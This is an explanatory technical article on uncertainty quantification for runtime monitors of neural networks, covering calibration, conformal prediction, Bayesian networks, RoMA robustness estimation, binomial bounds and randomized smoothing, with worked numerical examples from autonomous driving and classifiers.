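# Uncertainty quantification for runtime monitors that predict neural network behaviour

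## What a runtime monitor predicts and what calibration means

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system in operation and flags or rejects outputs that are likely to be wrong or unsafe. Many of the systems that need one contain a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable weights that engineers fit to example data. A network returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong output. The monitor is also a predictor, often a second neural network, so it will sometimes miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Uncertainty quantification is a set of methods for estimating how uncertain a prediction is. Calibration is how closely those estimates match the errors that occur. For example, if a well-calibrated monitor gives a 5% chance of failure on a thousand occasions, about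 fifty failures should follow.

### A steering network and its monitor

NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network turns the image from a car's front camera into driving commands such as a steering angle. It learns to imitate a human driver from camera images paired with what the driver did at that moment. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) attaches a monitor to networks of this design in a driving simulator. While the car drives, the monitor computes an uncertainty score from the network itself and compares it with a threshold derived from ordinary driving. A score above the threshold is a warning that the car may be about to leave the road. The car should then ask a human to take over or start another fail-safe mechanism.

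Fallbacks vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a car that switches on its warning lights and slowly comes to a stop; when the decision is less urgent, the system can pass it to a human expert or ask the user for more information. The driving system in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) has a cautious second controller, which makes no automatic lane changes, keeps a following distance of 5 metres and cuts speed by 40%. Once active, it keeps control for a minimum number of time steps and then gives it back. The Simplex architecture in control engineering is a stricter form of this arrangement, in which the backup controller is certified as safe in advance.

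The fallback matters for the statistics because it determines how much harm each kind of error does. A missed failure can cause a crash, while a false alarm makes the ride less comfortable, or does more serious harm if the fallback is a full stop in traffic.

### Three things a monitor can predict

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) say that a network misbehaves if its outputs cause the whole system to violate its requirements. For the car, they consider two violations, collisions and leaving the road. They explain that it is hard for a monitor to predict whether the next steering angle is wrong. An image classifier is wrong when it gives the wrong label, but usually nobody knows the best steering angle in a new situation. Even if the best angle were known, there is no obvious size of deviation at which an angle becomes an error.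 A run of slightly poor angles may do no harm, or may put the car in a ditch.

A monitor of this kind makes a yes-or-no prediction. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) defines it as whether the system, from its current state, can reach any of a given set of unsafe states within a time limit. The monitor outputs 1 if it predicts that the system can, and 0 otherwise. A false positive is a 1 when the system cannot reach an unsafe state within the limit, and a false negative is a 0 when it can. Bortolussi and colleagues consider false negatives the more important error because they can compromise safety.

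Other monitors predict a probability, namely the chance that the network's output survives a small change to its input. Write $F$ for a classifier, $x$ for the input and $\delta$ for a random disturbance, such as slight noise in the camera image. The quantity of interest is

$$p(x) = P\big(F(x+\delta) = F(x)\big).$$

For a steering network, which outputs a numerical angle, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the angle changes by less than some tolerance. In both cases, the probability depends on the distribution of $\delta$, so an output that stays the same under sensor noise 99.9% of the time may still change in snow.

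The remaining quantity is how far the system is from failure. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time, such as "for the next 10 seconds, stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle". Checking such a requirement can give a yes or a no, but STL also has rules for calculating a number, the satisfaction margin. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) sets out these rules. The margin of "distance greater than 2" at one moment is the distance minus 2. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the period, "and" takes the lower of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign. If a car's distance from the obstacle is 6, 3.5, 2.4 and then 5 metres, the margin is 0.4 metres. If its closest approach were 1.7 metres, the margin would be −0.3 metres and the car would violate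 the requirement. For a system with several possible futures, the relevant number is the smallest margin among them.

A monitor that predicts the margin can treat a state that is safe by 5 metres differently from one that is safe by 5 centimetres, whereas a yes-or-no prediction labels both as safe.

### Two meanings of robustness

The literature uses "robustness" for both of the last two quantities, which causes confusion. Perturbation robustness is the degree to which a network's output at a given input stays the same when that input changes slightly, regardless of any requirement. The satisfaction margin, which papers on STL call "robustness" or "space robustness", measures a trajectory against a requirement.

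Both notions are called robustness because both measure how large a disturbance it takes to change something. Cairoli and colleagues describe the margin as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before the verdict on the requirement changes. Perturbation robustness concerns disturbances to the network's input, while the margin concerns disturbances to the system's trajectory, so a system can have one without the other. A steering network that returns "straight ahead" for every image has perfect perturbation robustness, but it will leave the road at the first bend, with a negative satisfaction margin. A network whose steering angle changes with the slightest camera noise may still keep a comfortable margin on a wide, empty road.

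### Frequentist and Bayesian statements

Suppose the steering network fails on an unknown share of rainy drives, and engineers have seen it fail on three out of ten such drives. How much do they know about the share?

Frequentist statistics treats the share as a fixed number and the data as random, so probability describes how a procedure behaves over many repetitions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) defines a 95% confidence interval as the output of a procedure that, applied to many fresh datasets, would give intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. For three failures in ten, the usual exact construction gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.65. The 95% describes the procedure, and a frequentist assigns no probability to whether this particular interval contains the true share.

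Bayesian statistics treats the data as given and puts a probability distribution on the unknown share. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what one assumes before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the share. Rescaling the result so that it totals 1 gives the posterior. For example, if the prior is Beta(2, 2), a broad distribution centred on one half, then three failures and seven successes give the posterior Beta(5, 9). The middle 95% of this posterior runs from 0.14 to 0.61. This range is called a credible interval, and the share lies inside it with probability 95%, given the prior, the model and the data.

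The two intervals differ because, with only ten drives, the prior still has influence. With 300 failures in 1,000 drives, both would run from about 0.27 to 0.33. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under regularity conditions and with a correct model, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate and the two kinds of interval converge. This agreement is not assured with little data or a wrong model. In general, credible intervals do not have guaranteed frequentist coverage: over repeated datasets, a 95% credible interval may contain the true value more or less often than 95% of the time.

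Confidence and credible intervals both estimate a fixed quantity, such as a failure rate or an average. A monitor more often needs a prediction interval, which should contain a single future observation and can be much wider. Suppose a car's offset from the centre of its lane varies between stretches of road with a known standard deviation of 0.20 metres, and averages 0.30 metres to the right over 100 independent stretches. If the offsets follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.26 to 0.34 metres. The 95% prediction interval for the next stretch is −0.09 to 0.69 metres, roughly ten times as wide. If an engineer used the confidence interval as a forecast, the car's offset would fall outside it on most stretches.

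### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

More driving data would shrink the confidence interval in that example towards zero, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because the car's offset varies from one stretch of road to the next. Statisticians call this remaining variation aleatoric or data uncertainty. A smeared lens that hides the lane markings also creates it. Epistemic or model uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model or its weights, and better data or a better model can in principle reduce it. For example, a snow-covered road creates model uncertainty for a network trained only on sunny roads.

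The variance of a prediction splits along the same line. With $y$ for the outcome and $\theta$ for the network's weights,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big).$$

The first term is the noise that would remain if we knew the weights, averaged over the plausible weights. The second is how much the expected outcome varies across plausible weights.

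The boundary is less firm than the formula suggests, because what counts as noise often depends on what the model leaves out. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is predictable in principle to someone who tracks the die's motion but random to everyone else. They also divide model uncertainty by source: training runs differ by chance, the training set is only one of many possible samples, the chosen type of network may be unable to express the truth, and the conditions of use may differ from those of training. Monitors are most valuable in the last case, but that is also where a method may show no extra uncertainty, because most methods are calibrated only for data like those seen before.

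### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a frequentist method that turns the output of any predictor into a prediction interval or a set of possible labels. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the procedure in general form. Suppose a monitor predicts the satisfaction margin of the next ten seconds of driving, and a simulator supplies the true margins. The procedure then runs as follows.

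1. Train the predictor $f$ on one part of the data and hold out $n$ further cases for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is large when the prediction is bad. Here the score is the absolute error, $|y - f(x)|$.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of future cases that the interval may miss. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean "round up".
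4. For a new case, report the interval from $f(x) - \hat q$ to $f(x) + \hat q$.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule selects the 90th smallest score, since $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If that score is an error of 0.3 metres, a predicted margin of 0.5 metres gives an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, and the car can carry on. A predicted margin of 0.2 metres gives an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 metres. This interval includes negative margins, which are violations, so the monitor can warn even though the predicted margin itself is safe.

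This works for any predictor, including a poor one, as a short proof in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows. Adding the new case's score to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores to rank. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100, and the interval contains the true value in exactly those cases. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

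The $n+1$ in the rule accounts for the new case. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 calibration cases, the rule selects the 91st smallest score, because the 90th would give a coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. The $n+1$ also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. With eight cases, the rule would select the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The threshold is then infinite, as *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) states, so the interval includes every possible value. A finite interval at this $\alpha$ requires at least nine cases.

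The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case has the same joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive frames from one video are not, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. The assumption also fails when the car drives in weather or on roads that are missing from the calibration set.

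Even under exchangeability, the guarantee is an average, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the average is taken over both the new case and the calibration set. If 80% of driving is in dry weather and the rest is in rain, intervals that contain the truth 95% of the time in dry weather and only 70% of the time in rain still reach 90% overall. A driver in the rain would want conditional coverage, meaning 90% for drives like this one, but no method can provide that for every possible input without further assumptions about the data. An engineer also has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky draw. For independent data and scores without ties, the coverage from a set of 99 cases varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation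 of about 3 percentage points.

The usefulness of the intervals depends on the choice of score. Absolute error gives every interval the same width, however hard the case. If the predictor also supplies an estimate $\sigma(x)$ of its typical error, dividing the absolute error by $\sigma(x)$ gives the interval $f(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$, which is wider for inputs with larger estimated error. Any method can supply this estimate, including a Bayesian one, so conformal and Bayesian methods can be combined. The coverage guarantee holds even if the scores are pure noise, but the resulting prediction sets are then too large to be informative.

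For a yes-or-no monitor, the output is a set of labels. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label. With a threshold of 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network assigns a state 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", the set is {safe}. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both labels, which means the prediction is inconclusive.

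### Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. One chooses a prior $p(\theta)$ and combines it with the likelihood of the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to obtain the posterior

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta),$$

which gives high probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

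$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

The middle 90% of the predictive distribution is a prediction interval that accounts for both data and model uncertainty. It is the Bayesian counterpart of the conformal prediction interval.

Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so in practice one averages over a handful of weight settings drawn from the posterior or an approximation of it. Suppose four sampled steering networks process the same image and return expected angles of 2, 3, 3 and 8 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1. The mean is 4 degrees. The spread of the four angles contributes a variance of 5.5 and the noise contributes 1, so most of the uncertainty about this image lies in the model. A monitor could reasonably use the 5.5 as its warning score.

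Methods differ in how they obtain the samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle moving across a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability, and records the particle's positions as samples. With enough steps, the samples follow the true posterior, but each step requires passes over the whole training set, which is too slow for large problems. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often independent normal distributions for the weights, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It is much faster, but the true posterior is almost never in that family. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the credible intervals may therefore stay miscalibrated however much data one collects.

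Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a common training technique that disables a random selection of the network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the network repeatedly on the same image, the outputs differ, and their spread serves as the measure of uncertainty. Deep ensembles are a more direct method, in which engineers train the same design several times from different random starting weights and use the disagreement between the trained networks as the measure of uncertainty. This requires training several networks and having enough computing power in the car to run them side by side.

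Authors disagree on whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them as a non-Bayesian alternative for estimating uncertainty. Grewal and colleagues count them, along with dropout, among Bayesian methods. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats an ensemble as a crude approximation to the posterior, with a spike at each of several locally most probable settings of the weights. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) describe both ensembles and variational inference with one mathematical theory.

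*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that ensembles average over an exact posterior. Its argument allows any distribution as the prior and chooses one that makes the training data most probable, a practice called empirical Bayes. Such a prior puts all its weight on networks that fit the data as well as possible. These networks all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior identical to the prior. An ensemble of best-fitting networks is one such distribution. The mathematics is sound if the ensemble's members do reach the best fit, but anyone who thinks a prior should express knowledge from before the data will not accept one chosen entirely from the data. Whether an ensemble is called Bayesian matters little for a monitor, because its spread comes with no guarantee of coverage either way.

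### Calibration of intervals, probabilities and warnings

How calibration is defined depends on the monitor's output. For intervals and prediction sets, it is measured by coverage, the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true value. A method with a nominal coverage of 90% should come close to 90% on new cases, within the chance variation that a statistical test allows for. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value, so one has to check the width as well as the coverage.

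For probabilities, the measure is calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the frequency of the event. The usual method sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. For example, a monitor might assess 1,000 short drives. It gives 800 of them failure probabilities that average 2%, and 24 of these drives (3%) end in failure. It gives the other 200 an average of 40%, and 60 of them (30%) fail. The gaps are 1 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$ points. This small average hides the 10-point gap in the group where the monitor's output matters. Haußmann and colleagues make the more general criticism that the measure can hide failures and depends on how the bins are drawn.

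Two rates measure how well a monitor warns. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning, and the miss rate is the share of failures that trigger none. If the same monitor warns on the 200 drives that it rates as risky, it raises 140 false alarms among 916 harmless drives, a rate of 15%, and misses 24 of 84 failures, or 29%. For a monitor that rejects predictions, the rejection rate also matters. This is the share of all predictions that it rejects, here 20%. Perfect calibration would not prevent misses. A monitor that gave every drive the average failure probability of 8.4% would have a calibration error of zero but could not tell a dangerous drive from a safe one.

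Designers often choose the false alarm rate in advance. Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell shape, to their monitor's scores in ordinary driving, then set the threshold so that the fitted curve gives a chosen false alarm rate, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The threshold is calibrated if the actual rate matches the chosen one, which depends on how well the curve describes the rare high scores. The ranking argument from conformal prediction doesn't need a fitted curve. If the monitor warns only when a score exceeds the highest score among 999 harmless calibration cases, the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,000 on average, provided the calibration cases and new harmless cases are exchangeable.

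Neither threshold limits the miss rate, because the calibration data contain no failures. One can cap it the same way, by ranking the scores of known failures and warning whenever a new score reaches the lowest of them. A cap of 10% requires at least 9 recorded failures and a cap of 1% at least 99, and the recorded failures must be of the same kind as future ones.

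## Estimating robustness at runtime by perturbing the input

A monitor can test directly whether small disturbances change a network's output by making slightly altered copies of the current input, running the network on each, and recording how the outputs change. This estimates perturbation robustness, the probability $p(x)$ defined above, which this section calls "robustness". Estimating it is difficult because a good network rarely changes its output, so several hundred copies may not produce a single failure.

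### RoMA: fitting a curve to confidence scores

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, gets around this by measuring how close each copy comes to failing. Levy and Katz (2021) designed it for image classifiers subject to random faults such as a scratched camera lens. They took the idea from jet engine manufacturers, who estimate how often an engine will fail and use that rate in the safety analysis. They count a copy as failing if the network gives it a different label from the original image with confidence above a threshold, 60% in their experiments. Less confident errors don't count, because a safety-critical system should warn its operator of low confidence anyway.

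The algorithm has five steps.

1. Draw $n$ random copies of the image, changing each pixel value by at most a fixed amount. The main experiments use 1,000 copies.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any label other than the original one.
3. Check whether these $n$ values could come from a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails.
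4. If the values fail the test, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value $v$ by $(v^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, or by $\ln v$ if $\lambda = 0$. Software picks the $\lambda$ that brings the data closest to a normal shape. Test again, and if the values still fail, stop without an answer.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, count how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean, and read the failure probability off the normal curve.

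For one image, the recorded confidences have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of copies should fail. For another image, which needs the transformation, the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal curve gives a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000.

The algorithm doesn't give a confidence interval for its estimates. For the second estimate, if the mean and standard deviation came from 1,000 copies and the normal curve were exactly right, a 95% interval would run from roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is quite informative for so few copies. But the curve may not be right so far from the mean. Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom looks much like a normal curve with slightly heavier tails, yet it puts about 1 in 1,000 of its values beyond 3.7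 standard deviations, ten times as many as the normal curve does. With only a few hundred samples, a test can easily fail to distinguish the two. Levy and Katz accept normality only if the test's p-value exceeds 0.15, a stricter rule than the customary 0.05, and they regard this as making the scores sound. But passing the test doesn't establish that the extreme tail is normal, and the failure probability depends on that tail.

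The method also gives no answer for some inputs. Without the transformation, only 1,282 of 10,000 test images passed the normality test. With it, the algorithm returned a score for 90% of images at one perturbation size and for 82% of queries across a range of sizes. Levy and Katz suggest drawing more copies or evaluating other input points. A monitor can't use the second remedy because it has to assess the input the system is processing now, so its designers must decide whether "no answer" counts as a warning.

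Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, replace the normal curve with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any label's confidence when a random rotation or change of brightness alters the image, and let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest confidences on the original. The label cannot change while $Z$ is below $d$, and for every $t > 0$

$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}.$$

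The expectation on the right is unknown, so the method estimates it from 200 perturbed copies of the input, repeats this 30 times, takes the largest bound and divides it by 0.9 for safety. If the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean, as the guarantee assumes, the chance that the reported bound is too low is below $(1/3)^{30}$. If the standard deviation were ten times the mean, the same formula would allow a chance of up to 55%. A quantity that is tiny for 99 copies in 100 and very large for the other one has about that ratio, so the assumption is least reliable when failures are rare.

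### RoMA as a monitor for language models

Levy, Ashrov and Katz adapted RoMA to language models in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) and asked whether it could serve as a runtime monitor. RoMA needs only the model's confidence scores, so it works even when the weights are secret.

RoMA's accuracy was first checked on much smaller networks, where an algorithm called Exact Count can compute the true share of inputs that violate a property. On the six networks that Exact Count finished within 24 hours, RoMA's estimates were off by 0.06 to 1 percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took 4 to 62 minutes and was faster on two of them. Exact Count ran out of time on a seventh network and on five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA produced estimates for the five aircraft networks in 10 to 15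 minutes, but there were no exact answers to compare them with.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the six networks violate the property on 11% to 95% of inputs. At such rates, counting violations among 10,000 random inputs would also give an error of about one percentage point or less. RoMA is meant to estimate rare failures, and for a network that fails 1% of the time, an error of one percentage point is as large as the failure rate itself.

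Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Both versions were trained to label sentences as positive or negative, and both were tested on 1,821 sentences. In one experiment they perturbed the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent the text inside the model, to approximate small changes in meaning. The confidence scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. On average, the models kept more than 50% confidence in the correct label for about 97% of perturbed copies. The whole test set took under 36 minutes, or a little over a second per sentence, which might be fast enough for content moderation but is too slow for driving.

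The other experiment simulated typing errors by replacing single characters. The scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation, so the method's guarantee did not apply. Levy and colleagues still computed robustness scores of 94.4% and 93.9% from 500 sentences with 500 altered copies each. Because the number of possible single-character errors is limited, they could then try them all on the full test set, which gave exact scores of 94.6% and 93.8%. They take this as a sign that the estimates can be useful without normality. The close match probably also reflects the easy conditions, since failures were common and the errors for individual sentences could cancel out in the average. A monitor can't rely on that cancellation because it has to be right about each sentence. The typing-error study also took more than ten hours, or at least 20 seconds per sentence.

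BERT chooses between two labels, so one can record its confidence in the wrong one, but a chatbot writes free text and has no such label. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar) uses a frequentist test of whether perturbing the prompt changes the chatbot's responses. The test reports a measure of the size of the change and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the perturbation had no effect. It does not determine whether the change is harmful or when it should raise an alarm.

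### Counting failures

Instead of fitting a curve, the monitor can count how many of the $n$ copies fail. This count, $k$, follows a binomial distribution if the copies are drawn independently from the chosen distribution of disturbances, which the monitor can ensure because it makes the copies itself. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the confidence scores' distribution.

The usual frequentist interval for such a count is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its one-sided upper bound is the largest failure probability that the data do not rule out:

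$$p_U = \sup\{\,p : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \le k) > \alpha\,\}.$$

If each copy fails with probability $p$, the chance that none of 100 copies fails is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% at $p = 2.95\%$, so 100 copies without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 2.95% on $p$. As a rule of thumb, the bound after $n$ copies without a failure is about $3/n$, so reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 copies. Levy and Katz cite an aviation standard of one extremely improbable failure in $10^9$ operating hours. They turned to the normal curve because a bound of one in $10^9$ per input would take three billion copies.

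With a Beta$(a, b)$ prior, the posterior after $k$ failures in $n$ copies is Beta$(a+k,\ b+n-k)$. The table gives the 95% upper bound when none of 100 copies fails.

| Method | Posterior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | none | 2.95% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 101) | 2.92% |
| Beta(1, 999) prior | Beta(1, 1099) | 0.27% |

The uniform prior has the same effect as one additional surviving copy, so it barely changes the bound. The Beta(1, 999) prior, whose mean is one failure in 1,000, makes the bound eleven times smaller. But this prior already gives an upper bound of 0.30% before the monitor draws any copies, and the 100 copies only lower it to 0.27%. Clopper–Pearson would require 1,099 surviving copies to reach the same figure.

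If the prior is wrong, the data cannot easily correct it. Suppose the true failure probability for this input is 2%. One hundred copies will contain two failures on average, and none 13% of the time. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the upper bound of the credible interval would not reach 2% until about 15 copies had failed, which practically never happens at that rate. The interval would therefore miss the true value almost every time, although the posterior gives a 95% probability that the interval contains it.

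Engineers might reasonably base a prior on earlier inputs, but the inputs would have to be alike. In Levy and Katz's experiments, RoMA's estimate of the failure probability averaged 0.6% for images of trucks and 2.9% for images of cats, so a prior learned from trucks would be too optimistic for cats. Even among trucks, the standard deviation between images was 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that most are very stable and a few are fragile. A Beta(1, 999) prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 points and virtually excludes the fragile images, which a monitor is meant to find. If a Bayesian bound is tight after 100 perturbed copies, most of the evidence must come from the prior, so engineers should ask where the prior came from.

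All these calculations treat the network's weights as fixed; if the weights have a distribution of their own, so does the failure probability.

### Random noise and the worst case

A bound on the failure probability under random noise gives little information about robustness to an adversary, who can choose the perturbation. The difference between random and adversarial perturbations is large for inputs with many dimensions. Suppose a classifier separates two labels with a flat boundary, and its input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The image lies $5\sigma$ from the boundary, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of independent normal noise added to each number.

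Only the component of the noise in the direction of the boundary can change the label. That component has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the boundary is just over $5\sigma$ away, so a copy fails about once in 3.5 million. A monitor that tried a million copies would probably see no failure and report an upper bound of 3 in a million. But the whole noise vector typically has length $\sqrt{3072}\,\sigma$, or about $55\sigma$. An adversary who knows the direction of the boundary can change the label with a perturbation about one eleventh as long as these random ones, which almost never change it. Trying more copies would narrow the interval for the failure rate under random noise, but would not make it a better estimate of this worst case.

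Randomized smoothing does obtain a worst-case guarantee from random copies, but for a different classifier. It replaces the network's answer with a vote: add noise to the input many times, classify each copy, and return the most common label. Shifting the input slightly changes the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority keeps it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading label has probability $p_A$ above one half, no perturbation shorter than

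$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the result of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. Pautov and colleagues point out that the certificate covers only the voting classifier, which is much slower than the original network.

Since $p_A$ is unknown, the certificate uses a lower confidence bound estimated from the votes. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001 as standard practice. If all 100,000 copies agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $p_A$ is 99.993% and the certified radius is $3.8\sigma$. With 100 unanimous copies, the radius is only $1.5\sigma$. In the flat-boundary example, the vote has the same boundary as the original network, so 100,000 copies would certify a radius of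 $3.8\sigma$, while the true radius is $5\sigma$.

### Why Clopper–Pearson is conservative

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true value at least as often as their nominal level requires, and usually more often. With $n$ copies there are only $n+1$ possible counts, and so only $n+1$ possible intervals, whose coverage cannot be exactly 95% for every value of $p$. With 100 copies, the upper bound is lowest when there are no failures, and it is then 2.95%. If a reliable network's true failure probability is below 2.95%, the interval always contains it, so the coverage is 100% rather than the nominal 95%.

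Voráček shows how to remove the slack by adding a random number. In his smallest example, the goal is a 95% lower bound on the probability $p$ that a copy keeps its label, based on two copies. If both keep it, the ordinary bound is 0.224, because $0.224^2 = 0.05$, so a true value of 0.5 is always inside the interval. The randomized version draws $W$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and, when both copies keep the label, solves $W p^2 = 0.05$ for the bound. The interval then excludes 0.5 only when both copies keep the label and $W$ is below 0.2. If the true value is 0.5, this happens with probability $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, so the coverage is exactly 95%. Voráček proves that this works for every $p$ and every number of copies $n$, and that no other one-sided interval with the same guarantee excludes wrong values more often.

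Randomization is awkward for a monitor because the bound depends on $W$ as well as the evidence. After no failures in 100 copies, the randomized upper bound averages about 2.0%, compared with 2.95% for the conservative interval, but it can fall anywhere between 0 and 2.95%. One time in twenty it is zero, which 100 copies are too few to justify. Two identical monitors with identical evidence could also disagree on whether to warn. The randomized interval has correct coverage over many uses, which is enough for comparing certified classifiers over a whole test set, but the conservative interval is easier to defend for a single safety decision.

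### Stopping early

A monitor with limited time can save some of it by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Ten copies may be enough to show that an input is fragile, which makes the other 99,990 unnecessary. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A monitor that computes a new 95% interval after every copy, and decides whether to stop based on the result, has many chances to be wrong. If it continued indefinitely, at least one of its intervals would be certain to miss the true value.

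A confidence sequence fixes this by giving an interval after every copy, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ that all the intervals contain the true value. One construction updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and allows an error probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ at the update after $2^k$ copies. These probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$ however long the monitor runs.

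Voráček's other construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of $p$, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each copy will fail, at odds that would be fair if that value were true. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ units in a fair game is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 5%, one can therefore discard a candidate as soon as the gambler has 20 units. To place the bets, the gambler estimates the failure probability as $(k + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which is the Bayesian estimate for a Beta(½, ½) prior. A poor prior would make the gambler win more slowly and widen the intervals, but the guarantee would still hold.

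Allowing the test to stop early makes the bound looser for the same number of copies. After 100 copies without a failure, the betting method gives an upper bound of 5.7%, compared with 2.95% for the fixed-size interval, and it needs about 210 such copies to reach 2.95%. It still saves copies overall because most inputs are far from the borderline. When Voráček tested whether images were certifiably robust within a radius of 0.5, the betting method needed 531 copies on average, while an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976. The decision took about 0.05 seconds per image.

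Bayesian posteriors do not depend on the stopping rule, because the likelihood of the observed outcomes is the same whatever made the monitor stop. A Bayesian monitor can therefore stop early without correcting its posterior, although early stopping can reduce how often the credible interval contains the true value in repeated use.

### Comparing inputs already seen

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every input a classifier has received together with its output. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for earlier ones within a set distance that received a clearly different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a human to examine. It makes no perturbed copies of the input and does not estimate a probability. The distance can be between pixel values, or between embeddings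 from a second network, so that two images with similar content count as close.

The search is exact and each alarm is a demonstrated violation, so there is no sampling error. The monitor never runs the classifier a second time, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on the classifier's internal workings. Gupta and colleagues report detection times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, for networks with over 350 million parameters and inputs of about 150,000 dimensions. But the history has to fit in memory, and for the largest images they used machines with 256 gigabytes.

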